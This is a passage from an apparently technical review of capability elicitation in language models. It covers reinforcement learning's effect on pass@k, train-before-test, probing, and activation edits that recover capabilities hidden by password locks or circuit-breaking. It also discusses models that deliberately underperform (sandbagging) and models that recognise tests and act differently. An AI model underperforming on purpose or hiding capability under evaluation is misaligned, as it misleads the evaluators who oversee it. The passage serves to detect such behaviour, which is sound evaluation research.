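The paper also argues that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. Its evidence is perplexity, a measure that is lower when a model assigns higher probability to a text's tokens on average. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical solutions. But the test used only two problems, and an average can hide a rare step. If a solution is 1,000 tokens long and the base model gives one crucial token a probability of one in a million, that token raises the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4%, so the solution would look ordinary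 even though the base model would almost never write it.

By contrast, a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. They conclude that such training can teach a model new patterns of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning mostly improves its use of the patterns it already has. Evaluators who try to elicit capabilities with a large set of long demonstrations from a stronger model may therefore also be teaching new ones.

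*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes the same pattern on a smaller scale. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed, and the team cancelled a longer training run because of this result. Ten problems is a small sample, however. If training had made one in five such problems solvable, there would still have been an 11% chance of seeing none solved. The account limits its conclusion to the team's own training recipe.

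### New successes behind a falling average

A falling pass@256 shows that the trained model solves fewer problems in total. The trained model may still solve some problems that the base model could not, since larger losses on other problems can outweigh those gains.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard training makes such losses likely. During training, the model typically attempts each problem eight times. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate p is 1/8, and pass@256, which is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on a few ways of answering. The estimate of 1/8 may be too high, since a problem with a true success rate of 1% will sometimes produce one success in eight attempts, but even at 1%,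 pass@256 is already 92%.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the MATH problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set. On two harder tests, the last 15 epochs raised average pass@1 (the share of problems solved in a single attempt) from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts) from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model began solving some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved.

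Some of this movement would occur without any training. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 40% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If an evaluator ran two sets of 256 attempts on this unchanged model, it would have a 24% chance of failing in the first set and succeeding in the second. Anyone who counts newly solved problems therefore needs a second set of samples from the base model to measure how many problems change status by chance.

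Chen and colleagues provide firmer evidence from an intervention. When they restricted training to problems on which all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's level. Training on problems with more successes produced progressively larger declines. When every attempt is wrong, training can only make those wrong answers less likely. The model therefore came to solve more problems within 256 attempts without being shown a correct solution or rewarded for one.

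Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on the hard MATH problems, the easy ones or all of them, and measured pass@128 on three tests.

| Trained on | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 68.77 | 53.91 | 94.31 |
| All problems | 67.87 | 48.83 | 93.24 |
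| Hard problems | 69.87 | 52.98 | 94.51 |
| Easy problems | 66.38 | 49.18 | 92.47 |

The gains from hard problems are tiny; on MATH500, 0.2 points is a single problem. The losses from easy problems are larger and appear on all three tests. More informatively, when Nguyen and colleagues continued training on hard problems up to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but it rose steadily on the problems the original model had never solved. Sampling luck would produce some rise on these problems, because they were chosen because the original failed them, but it should do so with any training set, and training on all the problems did not help in the same way.

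The result also depends on the model and the task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that on AIME, a trained 7-billion-parameter model started ahead of its base model but fell behind as the number of attempts per problem (k) grew. The trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout. On Zebra Puzzle, a synthetic logic task that the models had probably seen less of in pre-training, training widened the range of problems that both sizes could solve.

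The main counterexample to the findings of Yue and colleagues is ProRL, a 2025 method that trains for much longer, on more varied tasks, and periodically resets the reference model that limits how far training can drift. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, ProRL produced sustained gains in reach on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar types of problem, but its gains levelled off on others. Nguyen and colleagues think both sets of findings can be right, because forgetting outweighs new successes where the base model already does well, as in school mathematics, while on unfamiliar tasks the model has little to forget and the new successes show.

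### Combining skills the model already has

A synthetic task lets researchers control what a model knows before training. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a set of functions that transform strings of text. Once a model had learned two functions separately, reinforcement learning taught it to apply one to the output of the other, including in pairings it had not practised. The skill carried over to chains of more than two functions, and to a different task if the model already had the individual skills that task required. Training the model to predict the same data word by word produced none of these results.

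Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found similar generalization in Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems that had more numbers than those in training, or whose solution trees had unfamiliar shapes. The models learned balanced trees first and still had difficulty with some lopsided ones.

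Other studies found that learning separate skills was not enough for models to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills until they often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same limit for operations on data structures, where models had to train on the combined tasks to succeed at them.

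Even training on combined tasks was not always enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models on chains of three to five algebra problems. Models that had first seen worked examples of two-part chains improved substantially, while those that knew the separate steps but had seen no chains did not improve. The paper describes this second result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues.

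The results may differ because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward, as the experiments on password-locked models showed. If Yuan's models sometimes combined two functions correctly by chance and the models in *Select and Improve* never did, the same method could work only on Yuan's models.

When a task has many steps, the same improvement can also count as greater reliability on each step or as a new capability on the whole task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it will complete the task 12% of the time. The original model could do every step, but it would almost certainly not finish the task in 256 attempts, while the trained model would be practically certain to finish at least once.

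The measure therefore matters when a study reports gains on combined problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on pairs of joined problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Because these figures are averages over eight attempts, they show that the models became much more reliable on longer chains, but not that the models were unable to solve such chains before training.

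### Where this leaves an evaluator

By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Even researchers who report new capabilities accept that standard reinforcement learning, applied to problems a model sometimes solves, mainly makes the model solve them more often. Researchers still disagree about how much more reinforcement learning can do with hard or unfamiliar problems, and about what counts as a new capability.

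Measurements of the trained models themselves are mostly consistent with this. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether they could predict a trained model's outputs from the base model using a linear approximation, which assumes that small changes to the weights have proportional effects. They measured the error by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The error was between 0.04 and 0.13 for models trained by reinforcement learning, and about 13 and 18 for two models trained on written solutions. In these runs, at least, reinforcement learning evidently changed the models much less than training on written solutions did.

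*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that this training changes the final choice of words without reshaping how models represent arithmetic errors internally. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly active by the end. It interprets them as new abilities, but they could also have existed in the base model without playing a measurable part in its reasoning. They are also few compared with the many features that training only strengthened.

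When training has raised a model's score, repeated sampling is a fairly easy way to check where the gain came from. The evaluator can give the original model a few hundred attempts at the problems that only the trained copy solved on its first try. If the original solves nearly all of these problems at least once, with sound reasoning, the copy's score is good evidence that the original already had the ability. If the original never solves them, the result is less informative, because the training may have taught the model something or the original's success rate may have been too low to show up.

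### What training for one task costs elsewhere

The same comparisons show that training can lower scores nobody was trying to change. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, training on all the MATH problems reduced pass@128 on Minerva by five points, although Minerva also tests mathematics. When training continued on hard problems alone, average accuracy on MATH500 also declined, because the model was forgetting how to solve easy problems.

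The researchers reproduced the effect in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, where they controlled all of the training. During pre-training, some digits were common and others rare. Reinforcement learning on mostly rare digits at first increased the number of images that the network could classify correctly within several attempts. As training continued, the network made more errors on the common digits and the total fell. A network that began reinforcement learning with random weights did not decline this way, presumably because it had no pre-trained ability to lose.

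The losses can be larger when the tasks have less in common. In the auditing game, two models with no password lock each lost 11 points on hacking exercises after training that gave them harmless habits. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on biology and then tests its hacking ability may therefore get a score that the fine-tuning has lowered.

Fine-tuning a model on one skill can lower its scores on others, which affects reports that quote several scores for one model. Suppose a model scores 50% on biology and 50% on hacking. A copy trained on biology scores 80% and 40%, and a copy trained on hacking scores 35% and 75%. If the evaluator tests only the biology copy, she will report 40% for hacking, although the unaltered model scores 50%. If she reports the best score on each test, she will report 80% and 75%, although none of the three models achieves both.

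Whether the second report is misleading depends on how it is used. Someone with the weights could make both copies and send each question to the better one, so the two scores fairly describe what that person could do with questions on separate subjects. They are poor evidence about a task that needs both skills together, since neither copy has both at that level. The scores can both be attributed to the original model only if each training run qualifies as elicitation on its own. The evaluator should say which copy produced each score and run every copy on every test, so that readers can see where each copy got worse.

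The same caution applies to a single test. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, longer training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) but lowered the share of the same problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). A copy trained to answer well the first time is therefore the wrong one to use when sampling hundreds of answers to find the model's limit.

### Giving every model the same preparation

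The comparisons so far have been between one model and versions trained from it. Developers and their customers more often compare unrelated models, which may have had different amounts of earlier practice without outsiders knowing.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this problem training on the test task, in their 2025 paper *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from contamination, in which a model has been trained on the test questions themselves. A developer might include thousands of multiple-choice science questions in training, none of them from the test. The resulting model may outscore another with the same knowledge of science but less training on such questions. The practice is legitimate, but it makes the scores hard to compare.

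Their remedy, train-before-test, is to fine-tune every model on the same relevant data before ranking them. Wang and Heckel (2026) summarise the results in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. After this fine-tuning, apparent gaps between newer and older models disappeared, which suggests that much of the newer models' lead had come from earlier training on similar tasks. Later work by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that the fine-tuning also made rankings more consistent across related tests, which often disagree without it.

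However, suitable training data can be hard to find. AIME has no official training set, and the one for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, consists largely of reading comprehension. The choice of data also affects the result. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 worked solutions from each of four collections, its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points.

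In March 2026 they proposed a version that needs only one labelled example. It first trains the model on that example by reinforcement learning, which teaches the model what kind of answer the test requires. It then trains the model on the test questions without their answers. The model generates 32 responses to each question, and the training rewards those that agree with the most common answer.

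This second stage can't add facts the model lacks, because the model itself is the only source of answers, but it can make the model more consistent. If 40% of its responses to a question are correct and the rest are scattered among many wrong answers, the correct answer wins the vote and training makes it more frequent. Training reinforces a mistake in the same way if 45% of the responses make it. The final score is therefore closer to how often the model's most common answer is right than to how often a single response is.

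Wang and Heckel tested models from five families on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MathQA, a multiple-choice test. Before further training, the correlation between the models' rankings on the two tests was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order on both. After the training, it was 0.91. On two tests whose rankings already agreed, the rankings still agreed after training.

Higher agreement is encouraging, because two tests of school mathematics should rank models in roughly the same order. But the rankings would also agree if scores after training depended mainly on how well a model responds to this kind of training, so agreement alone does not show that the new rankings reflect mathematical ability.

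The method prepares models on the test questions, so they might just learn answers to those particular questions. To check, Wang and Heckel prepared models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same, so this apparently did not happen.

### Reported gains that nearly vanish

Wang and Heckel then returned to the dispute over reinforcement learning, comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with published versions of it that other teams had trained for reasoning. In the published results, the trained versions beat the base model by 27 points on average. After every model had the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the trained versions. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept its lead, which agrees with what Yue and colleagues found about learning from a stronger model.

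Before preparation, a Llama base model with 3 billion weights scored 0.6% on MATH500, and its trained version scored 50.0%. After preparation, the base model scored 40.5% and the trained version 46.3%. As in the one-problem experiment, nearly all of the base model's gain must have come from using abilities it already had.

The scores before preparation came from other papers, which may have used different prompts and answer-length limits. Such differences probably explain part of the gap, and perhaps why the trained Llama version seems to get slightly worse with preparation. But a rise from 0.6% to 40.5% is too large for them to explain the main result unless the original test conditions had suppressed almost every correct answer. In that case, the low score would still have been a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability, so the conclusion would be much the same.

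The method had similar effects on a medical test in which a model reads a patient's history and test results and names the disease. Google's Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, worse than guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two prepared Qwen3 models did about as well as human doctors. An evaluator who used these models' scores before preparation to measure their medical knowledge would have badly underestimated it. In the auditing game, a single demonstration had a similar but smaller effect on models that weren't hiding anything.

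Preparation can also go badly wrong. When Wang and Heckel left out the labelled example, a general-purpose Qwen model learned to give appendicitis as its diagnosis in 99.93% of cases. The training rewarded these responses because they agreed with one another almost perfectly. An evaluator who looked only at the reward would have judged the training highly successful, although accuracy was 25%.

### Potential and the model as released

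One can object that these comparisons measure the wrong thing, because a hospital that buys a model will use it as it is. If that model gets 22% of diagnoses right, knowing that it might have scored 42% after training does little to help the patients.

The objection is correct about ordinary use, and a product comparison should not report a prepared score without the unprepared one. Suppose model A scores 60% as released and 62% after preparation, while model B rises from 30% to 65%. A customer who will use the model as released should choose A, and one who plans to fine-tune it has a small reason to prefer B. A safety evaluator assessing what someone with the weights could do should find B at least as worrying as A, which a ranking of the released models would not show.

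Models can rank very differently before and after fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, made 50 variants of a model with 1 billion weights, fine-tuned each on several kinds of task, and tested whether earlier measurements predicted which of two variants would do better afterwards. Choosing the variant with lower perplexity on ordinary text, a standard measure of progress in pre-training, was right in only 33% to 38% of pairs, worse than chance. Choosing the variant with the higher earlier score on the same kind of task, with one or five worked examples in the prompt, was right in 77% of pairs for questions that came with supporting documents, 57% for common-sense reasoning and only 47% for questions answered from memory.

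The score on questions with supporting documents was also the best single predictor overall, ranking about 70% to 77% of pairs correctly, depending on the task. A classifier that combined five measures reached about 75%. Many of the variants were close together, so some errors were unavoidable, and larger models might behave differently. Still, on this evidence, evaluators can't reliably predict how models will rank after training without training them.

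It is less clear that the ranking after preparation shows what abilities the models already had. Zeng and colleagues used each task's ordinary training set, which may have taught the variants new abilities as well as bringing out existing ones. Wang and Heckel's method supplies far less information, so it is more likely to measure what was already there. But the same preparation can suit one model and not another. A model that reaches only 42% may have less medical knowledge than one that reaches 86%, or it may have started with so few sensible answers that voting among them produced little useful training signal.

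The time needed to prepare a model for testing is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Testing a model with 0.6 billion weights on GSM8K took 19 minutes on its own. Supervised preparation and testing together took about 32 times as long, and Wang and Heckel's method took 6.6 times as long. Their method relies on a majority vote among answers, so it does not suit programming, where two correct programs can look quite different. Many tests of dangerous capability, including the hacking exercises in the auditing game, require similarly open-ended work, so evaluators still need demonstrations or an automatic check of the result for those tests.

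## Reading and editing a model's internal activations

Fine-tuning always leaves open whether the training added something to the model. Evaluators can avoid changing the weights by reading or editing the activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it runs. Reading them leaves the model's answers unchanged, but it usually requires training a small classifier, which may itself supply some of the measured ability. Editing them changes the answers, so the evaluator has to ask whether the new answers come from an ability the model already had.

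### What a probe contributes by itself

A linear probe multiplies each activation at one layer by a trained weight and adds up the results to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. Accurate predictions don't by themselves show that the model has computed the property, because activations also reflect which word the model is processing, and a probe trained on enough examples could memorize that *table* is usually a noun.

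*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorize. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to give each word one of 45 grammatical tags. For a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

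| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A hidden layer lets the probe combine activations in more complicated ways. With 1,000 hidden units, the probe scored 97.3% on the real tags, compared with 97.2% for the linear probe, but it could also learn most of the random tags. Its score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

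However, selectivity does not measure how much of a probe's score comes from the model. The control shows how much a probe could memorize, which may be more than it did memorize on the real grammatical task. The control score also depends on the activations. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer.

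Later work criticised the control task. It gives each word a single random tag, even a word like *love*, which can be a noun or a verb in real English. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible solution to the control is therefore a lookup table with no trained weights. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe ranked worst on selectivity although the other tests suggested the opposite, so the paper questions whether accuracy on random tags comes only from the probe. The method is still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

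Counting the effort a probe needs, as well as its accuracy, gives a clearer comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort using the theory that also underlies excess description length (EDL). It calculates how many bits it takes to send the tags to someone who has the activations but not the trained probe. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the real tags took 85 kilobits to send and the random ones took 470. That is about 0.09 and 0.5 bits per word for the 950,000 words in the training set.

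At the layer below, accuracy alone would have been misleading. The probe scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones, but the real tags took fewer bits, 163 kilobits compared with 267 for the random tags. An evaluator can apply the same comparison to other properties by checking whether a probe needs much less information to learn the true labels than to learn shuffled ones.

### Finding knowledge that the model does not express

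A probe can help evaluate a model's capabilities when the model's activations encode one answer but it outputs another. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In one task, which was to judge whether a sum was right, the model learned to accept a sum with Bob in the prompt only if the first digit was one too high.

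Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on prompts that mention Alice and applied them to prompts that mention Bob. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and 75% when they trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. Untruthful and truthful performance averaged 0.53 and 0.87 on the hard questions, so recovering 75% of the gap means an AUROC of about 0.79.

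The probes were not trained on any prompts with Bob, so they could not have learned to correct his particular mistakes. The models' activations must still have reflected the right answers. As a baseline, the researchers scored probes with random weights and found that reasonably good ones were fairly common. One successful probe is therefore weak evidence unless it clearly beats random ones.

Even a very accurate probe supports only a limited claim about capability. If it separates correct sums from incorrect ones, the model's activations contain information about which sums are correct, but the model might not be able to use that information to produce an answer. A yes-or-no classifier also can't produce a working program or a laboratory procedure. To find out what the model can produce, an evaluator has to edit the activations and let the model continue generating.

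### Four kinds of edit

The activations at a layer are a point *h* in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a useful direction in that space, researchers often average the activations separately for when the model answers honestly and when it underperforms, then subtract one average from the other. If *v* is a direction of length 1, then *h·v* is the activations' coordinate along it.

Steering adds the same amount to every coordinate along that direction, wherever it started:

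h → h + αv

A different edit removes the current coordinate and puts a chosen value *t* in its place:

h → h − (h·v)v + tv

Researchers can also disable attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier parts of the text, by setting their output to zero. Finally, they can add random noise and see whether the score rises, hoping that the noise will disrupt the underperformance before it damages the underlying ability. In the studies described here, researchers added the noise to the weights, so this is not strictly an activation edit.

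### Why steering failed and setting a value worked

Hofstätter and colleagues found that steering did not recover hidden capabilities and recommended fine-tuning. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, reached a different conclusion by setting the coordinate to its average value in honest runs. They applied the edit at five layers of each model, chosen by how closely the edit brought the model's answers to the honest ones.

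On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked score and the score with the password. The table shows this percentage for four of the models.

| Model | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Coordinate set to zero | Noise | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 | 102 | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 100 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
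| Llama-3-8B | 96 | 92 | 68 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 101 | 0 | 0 |

Le and colleagues attribute these differences to a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As they raised it between these values, accuracy stayed low at first, then rose steeply at about 31, or 61% of the way. Setting the coordinate to zero covers only 29% of the distance, so most of the ability stays hidden. In models whose honest value is already close to zero, setting the coordinate to zero can work as well as grafting.

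The same threshold could explain the earlier failure of steering. Adding 40 to a coordinate of −28 brings it to 12, which is still too low, but adding 96 would bring it to 68, so stronger steering might also succeed. The main comparison by Le and colleagues doesn't include steering at different strengths. It shows that the honest value is a good target, but not that one has to set the coordinate instead of adding to it.

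Grafting is unlikely to have taught the models the answers. It writes the same value into a layer for every question, so it cannot supply a different answer to each one. Le and colleagues also found that a direction calculated from school science questions could recover hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. School science covers little of the material on the biology test, so that knowledge must have come from the model. Two pairs of honest and locked examples were enough to recover 97% of the gap, although the researchers had already chosen the layers for that experiment.

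### Where grafting stops working

The results were less consistent on models that other researchers had locked. Grafting recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two Mistral models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, but only 44% on their version of Gemma-2-9B. It also worked on three specialised programming models that Le and colleagues had locked themselves. On Qwen3-4B, a general model, it recovered 39% of the hidden programming performance and lowered the model's score with the password by 22 points.

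The method failed against circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's activations when the password is missing. When Le and colleagues added this training to an ordinary lock, recovery fell from 99% to −11%, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The model still had the ability, since it did almost as well as before when given the password. The researchers think later layers disrupted the activations again after each edit.

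In a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the test measured only which answer letter the model preferred. The model's free-form text was largely incoherent, however, and recovery fell to 35% once the researchers required coherent answers. The 89% figure may show that the model could identify the right option, but it doesn't show that anyone could get useful text from it.

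A more basic limit is that the method needs honest examples. Le and colleagues knew the password, so they could record the model's activations when it answered well. An evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging may have no such recordings. The evaluator could make them on a harmless subject, as the school science experiment shows, but only if the model was hiding its ability there by the same means. A direction calculated from models prompted to underperform recovered about 0% in models with a trained lock. An attempt to find the direction without the password recovered only 28%.

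### Removing attention heads

Niyigaba and colleagues looked for the underperformance in how attention heads work together. They recorded each head's activations on 400 questions, once with a prompt asking for honest answers and once with one giving the model a reason to answer wrongly. They then measured which heads' activations varied together, divided the heads into groups, and found the heads that lost most of their connections within their group when the model underperformed. Setting these heads to zero raised the score.

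Disabling any part of a model might interfere with an instruction to underperform, so the researchers compared their selection with control sets containing the same number of heads. These were chosen at random from the whole model, chosen at random with the same number in each layer, or matched for how connected they were. They drew 20 sets of each kind. In all sixteen combinations of four models and four ways of grouping heads, disabling their selection raised the score more than the average for each kind of control. Performance under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points.

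They also tried replacing the zeros with small edits trained on correct demonstrations. The table shows MMLU scores when the prompt encouraged the model to underperform.

| Edit | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 27.3% |
| Random heads set to zero | 22.4% | 27.1% |
| Selected heads set to zero | 53.0% | 64.8% |
| Trained edit at random heads | 55.1% | 49.7% |
| Trained edit at selected heads | 71.4% | 70.3% |

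The comparison between the two kinds of zeroing is good evidence that the choice of heads matters. The trained edits are harder to interpret. Training at random heads more than doubled Mistral's score, so a large part of the gain came from the training itself rather than the choice of heads. Like a small fine-tuning run, a trained edit could teach the model a capability instead of revealing one it already had, even though the original weights stay unchanged.

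These models were underperforming because of their prompt, so an evaluator could have seen the same ability by removing it. A lock in the weights is a harder test, and on password-locked and circuit-broken versions of Mistral, removing heads added between 0 and 1.35 points to the scores from two prompting methods. Starting the model's answer with a phrase that committed it to answering correctly brought the two password-locked models to 57% and 50%. The trained edit reached about 52% on both, so overall it did no better than the starting phrase, which needs no access to activations.

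Noise was even less reliable. It raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27% to 56% when a prompt had caused the underperformance, but slightly lowered GPT-OSS-20B's. With noise, the password-locked Mistral models scored about 16% and the circuit-broken ones almost zero. Le and colleagues likewise recovered at most 3% of the gap with noise on their eleven locked models. A higher score under noise may be a useful sign of hidden ability, but these results suggest that an unchanged or lower score is little evidence against it.

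### States that the model never reaches by itself

The main objection to activation edits is that they may produce a state that no input would produce. The model could then give the expected answer by a route it never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network small enough to check by hand. For an input *x*, it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and then the output

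0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Only the third hidden value carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs this network on the number 3, which gives the hidden values (3, 0, 3). She then takes the direction that combines the first two values equally and replaces the coordinate along it with the one from a run on 7. The hidden values become (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The edit produces this output by setting the second value to 2, which no input could do, while the third value, which carries the input to the output, is still 3. The researcher could wrongly conclude from the output that she has found where the network stores its input.

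Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. Each test sentence named two people and stopped just before the name of the one who received something from the other, which the model had to supply. The researchers trained a direction in one layer to make the model prefer the wrong name. Copying only the coordinate along this direction from another run reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while copying all of the layer's activations increased it by 8%. Other researchers dispute how often this problem occurs in practice.

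Edits often push activations outside the range a model normally produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found this with three popular kinds of edit. Simple geometry makes it likely. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it may activate a pathway that ordinary inputs don't use. Grant and colleagues stress that whether it does harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

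A capability score measured after editing activations still applies to someone with the weights, because that person could make the same edit. The edit matters much more when estimating what a user could get by prompting, or what the model might do unprompted, since neither may ever lead to the edited state. To claim that the model already had the ability, the evaluator should check whether the edit could have supplied the answers. Copying activations from an honest run on the same question might also copy the answer. Grafting an average value avoids this problem, even if the resulting state is unnatural.

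### Checks on an edit

Several checks can show that an edit does not work as claimed, though passing them does not prove that it used the model's normal route:

- Apply a random edit of the same size. If it raises the score as much, the chosen direction or heads are not special. But a random edit is unlikely to activate an unused route, so this check cannot rule one out.
- Apply the edit to the model when it is answering honestly. A fall shows damage, and a rise shows that the edit helps for some reason other than removing the underperformance.
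- Remove the part of the edit that later layers cannot respond to. In GPT-2 Small, this reduced the effect found by Makelov and colleagues from 46.7% to 13.5%, so the inert part had been helping to activate an unused route. For a direction elsewhere in the model that did carry the relevant information, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

If training produced the edit, the evaluator should also compare it with copying the whole state, which requires no training. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines why a trained edit to part of a state often changes the output more than copying all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of −2. The part's larger effect therefore doesn't mean that it represents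 the concept more cleanly.

Much of the excess came from the training objective, which commonly rewards the edit for making the desired output ever more likely. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the edit to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. They measured how strongly a model prefers one answer to another, not test accuracy, but the same caution applies to elicitation. When an evaluator trains an edit to maximise a score, some of the gain may come from the edit rather than from a capability the model already had.

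Measuring how far edited activations are from normal ones can fail badly as a way to detect right answers produced by the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden routes in four language models. The routes stayed inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off showed which edits depended on them. On a task about pronouns, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying right answers that came through a planted route (AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46), because edits that used the routes tended to look more natural than edits that did not.

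Liu and Chen had more success with a check on the later layers. They limited each neuron there to the range of values it takes in ordinary runs that end in the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This identified the wrong routes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the routes pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refinement helped in only some of these cases.

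Trained edits were particularly likely to use the planted routes. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of their successes depended mainly on such a route when it was visible in individual neurons. This doesn't show that ordinary models contain many similar routes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits showed this kind of dependence. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task when the researchers kept the trained edit away from the directions the model normally uses.

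### Edits that suppress recognition of a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and co-authors (2025) used steering to make such a model act as if it were in ordinary use. Le and colleagues describe this as changing a disposition, whereas they aimed to recover a hidden capability.

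A change in a model's disposition doesn't show whether its capabilities have changed. A steered model may become less cautious without solving any more problems, or it may behave as intended but do worse on hard tasks because the edit has damaged its reasoning. To find out, an evaluator has to run the capability tests with the edit, without it, and with a random edit of the same size. If scores rise only with the edit that suppresses test recognition, the model was probably withholding some ability because it recognised the test.

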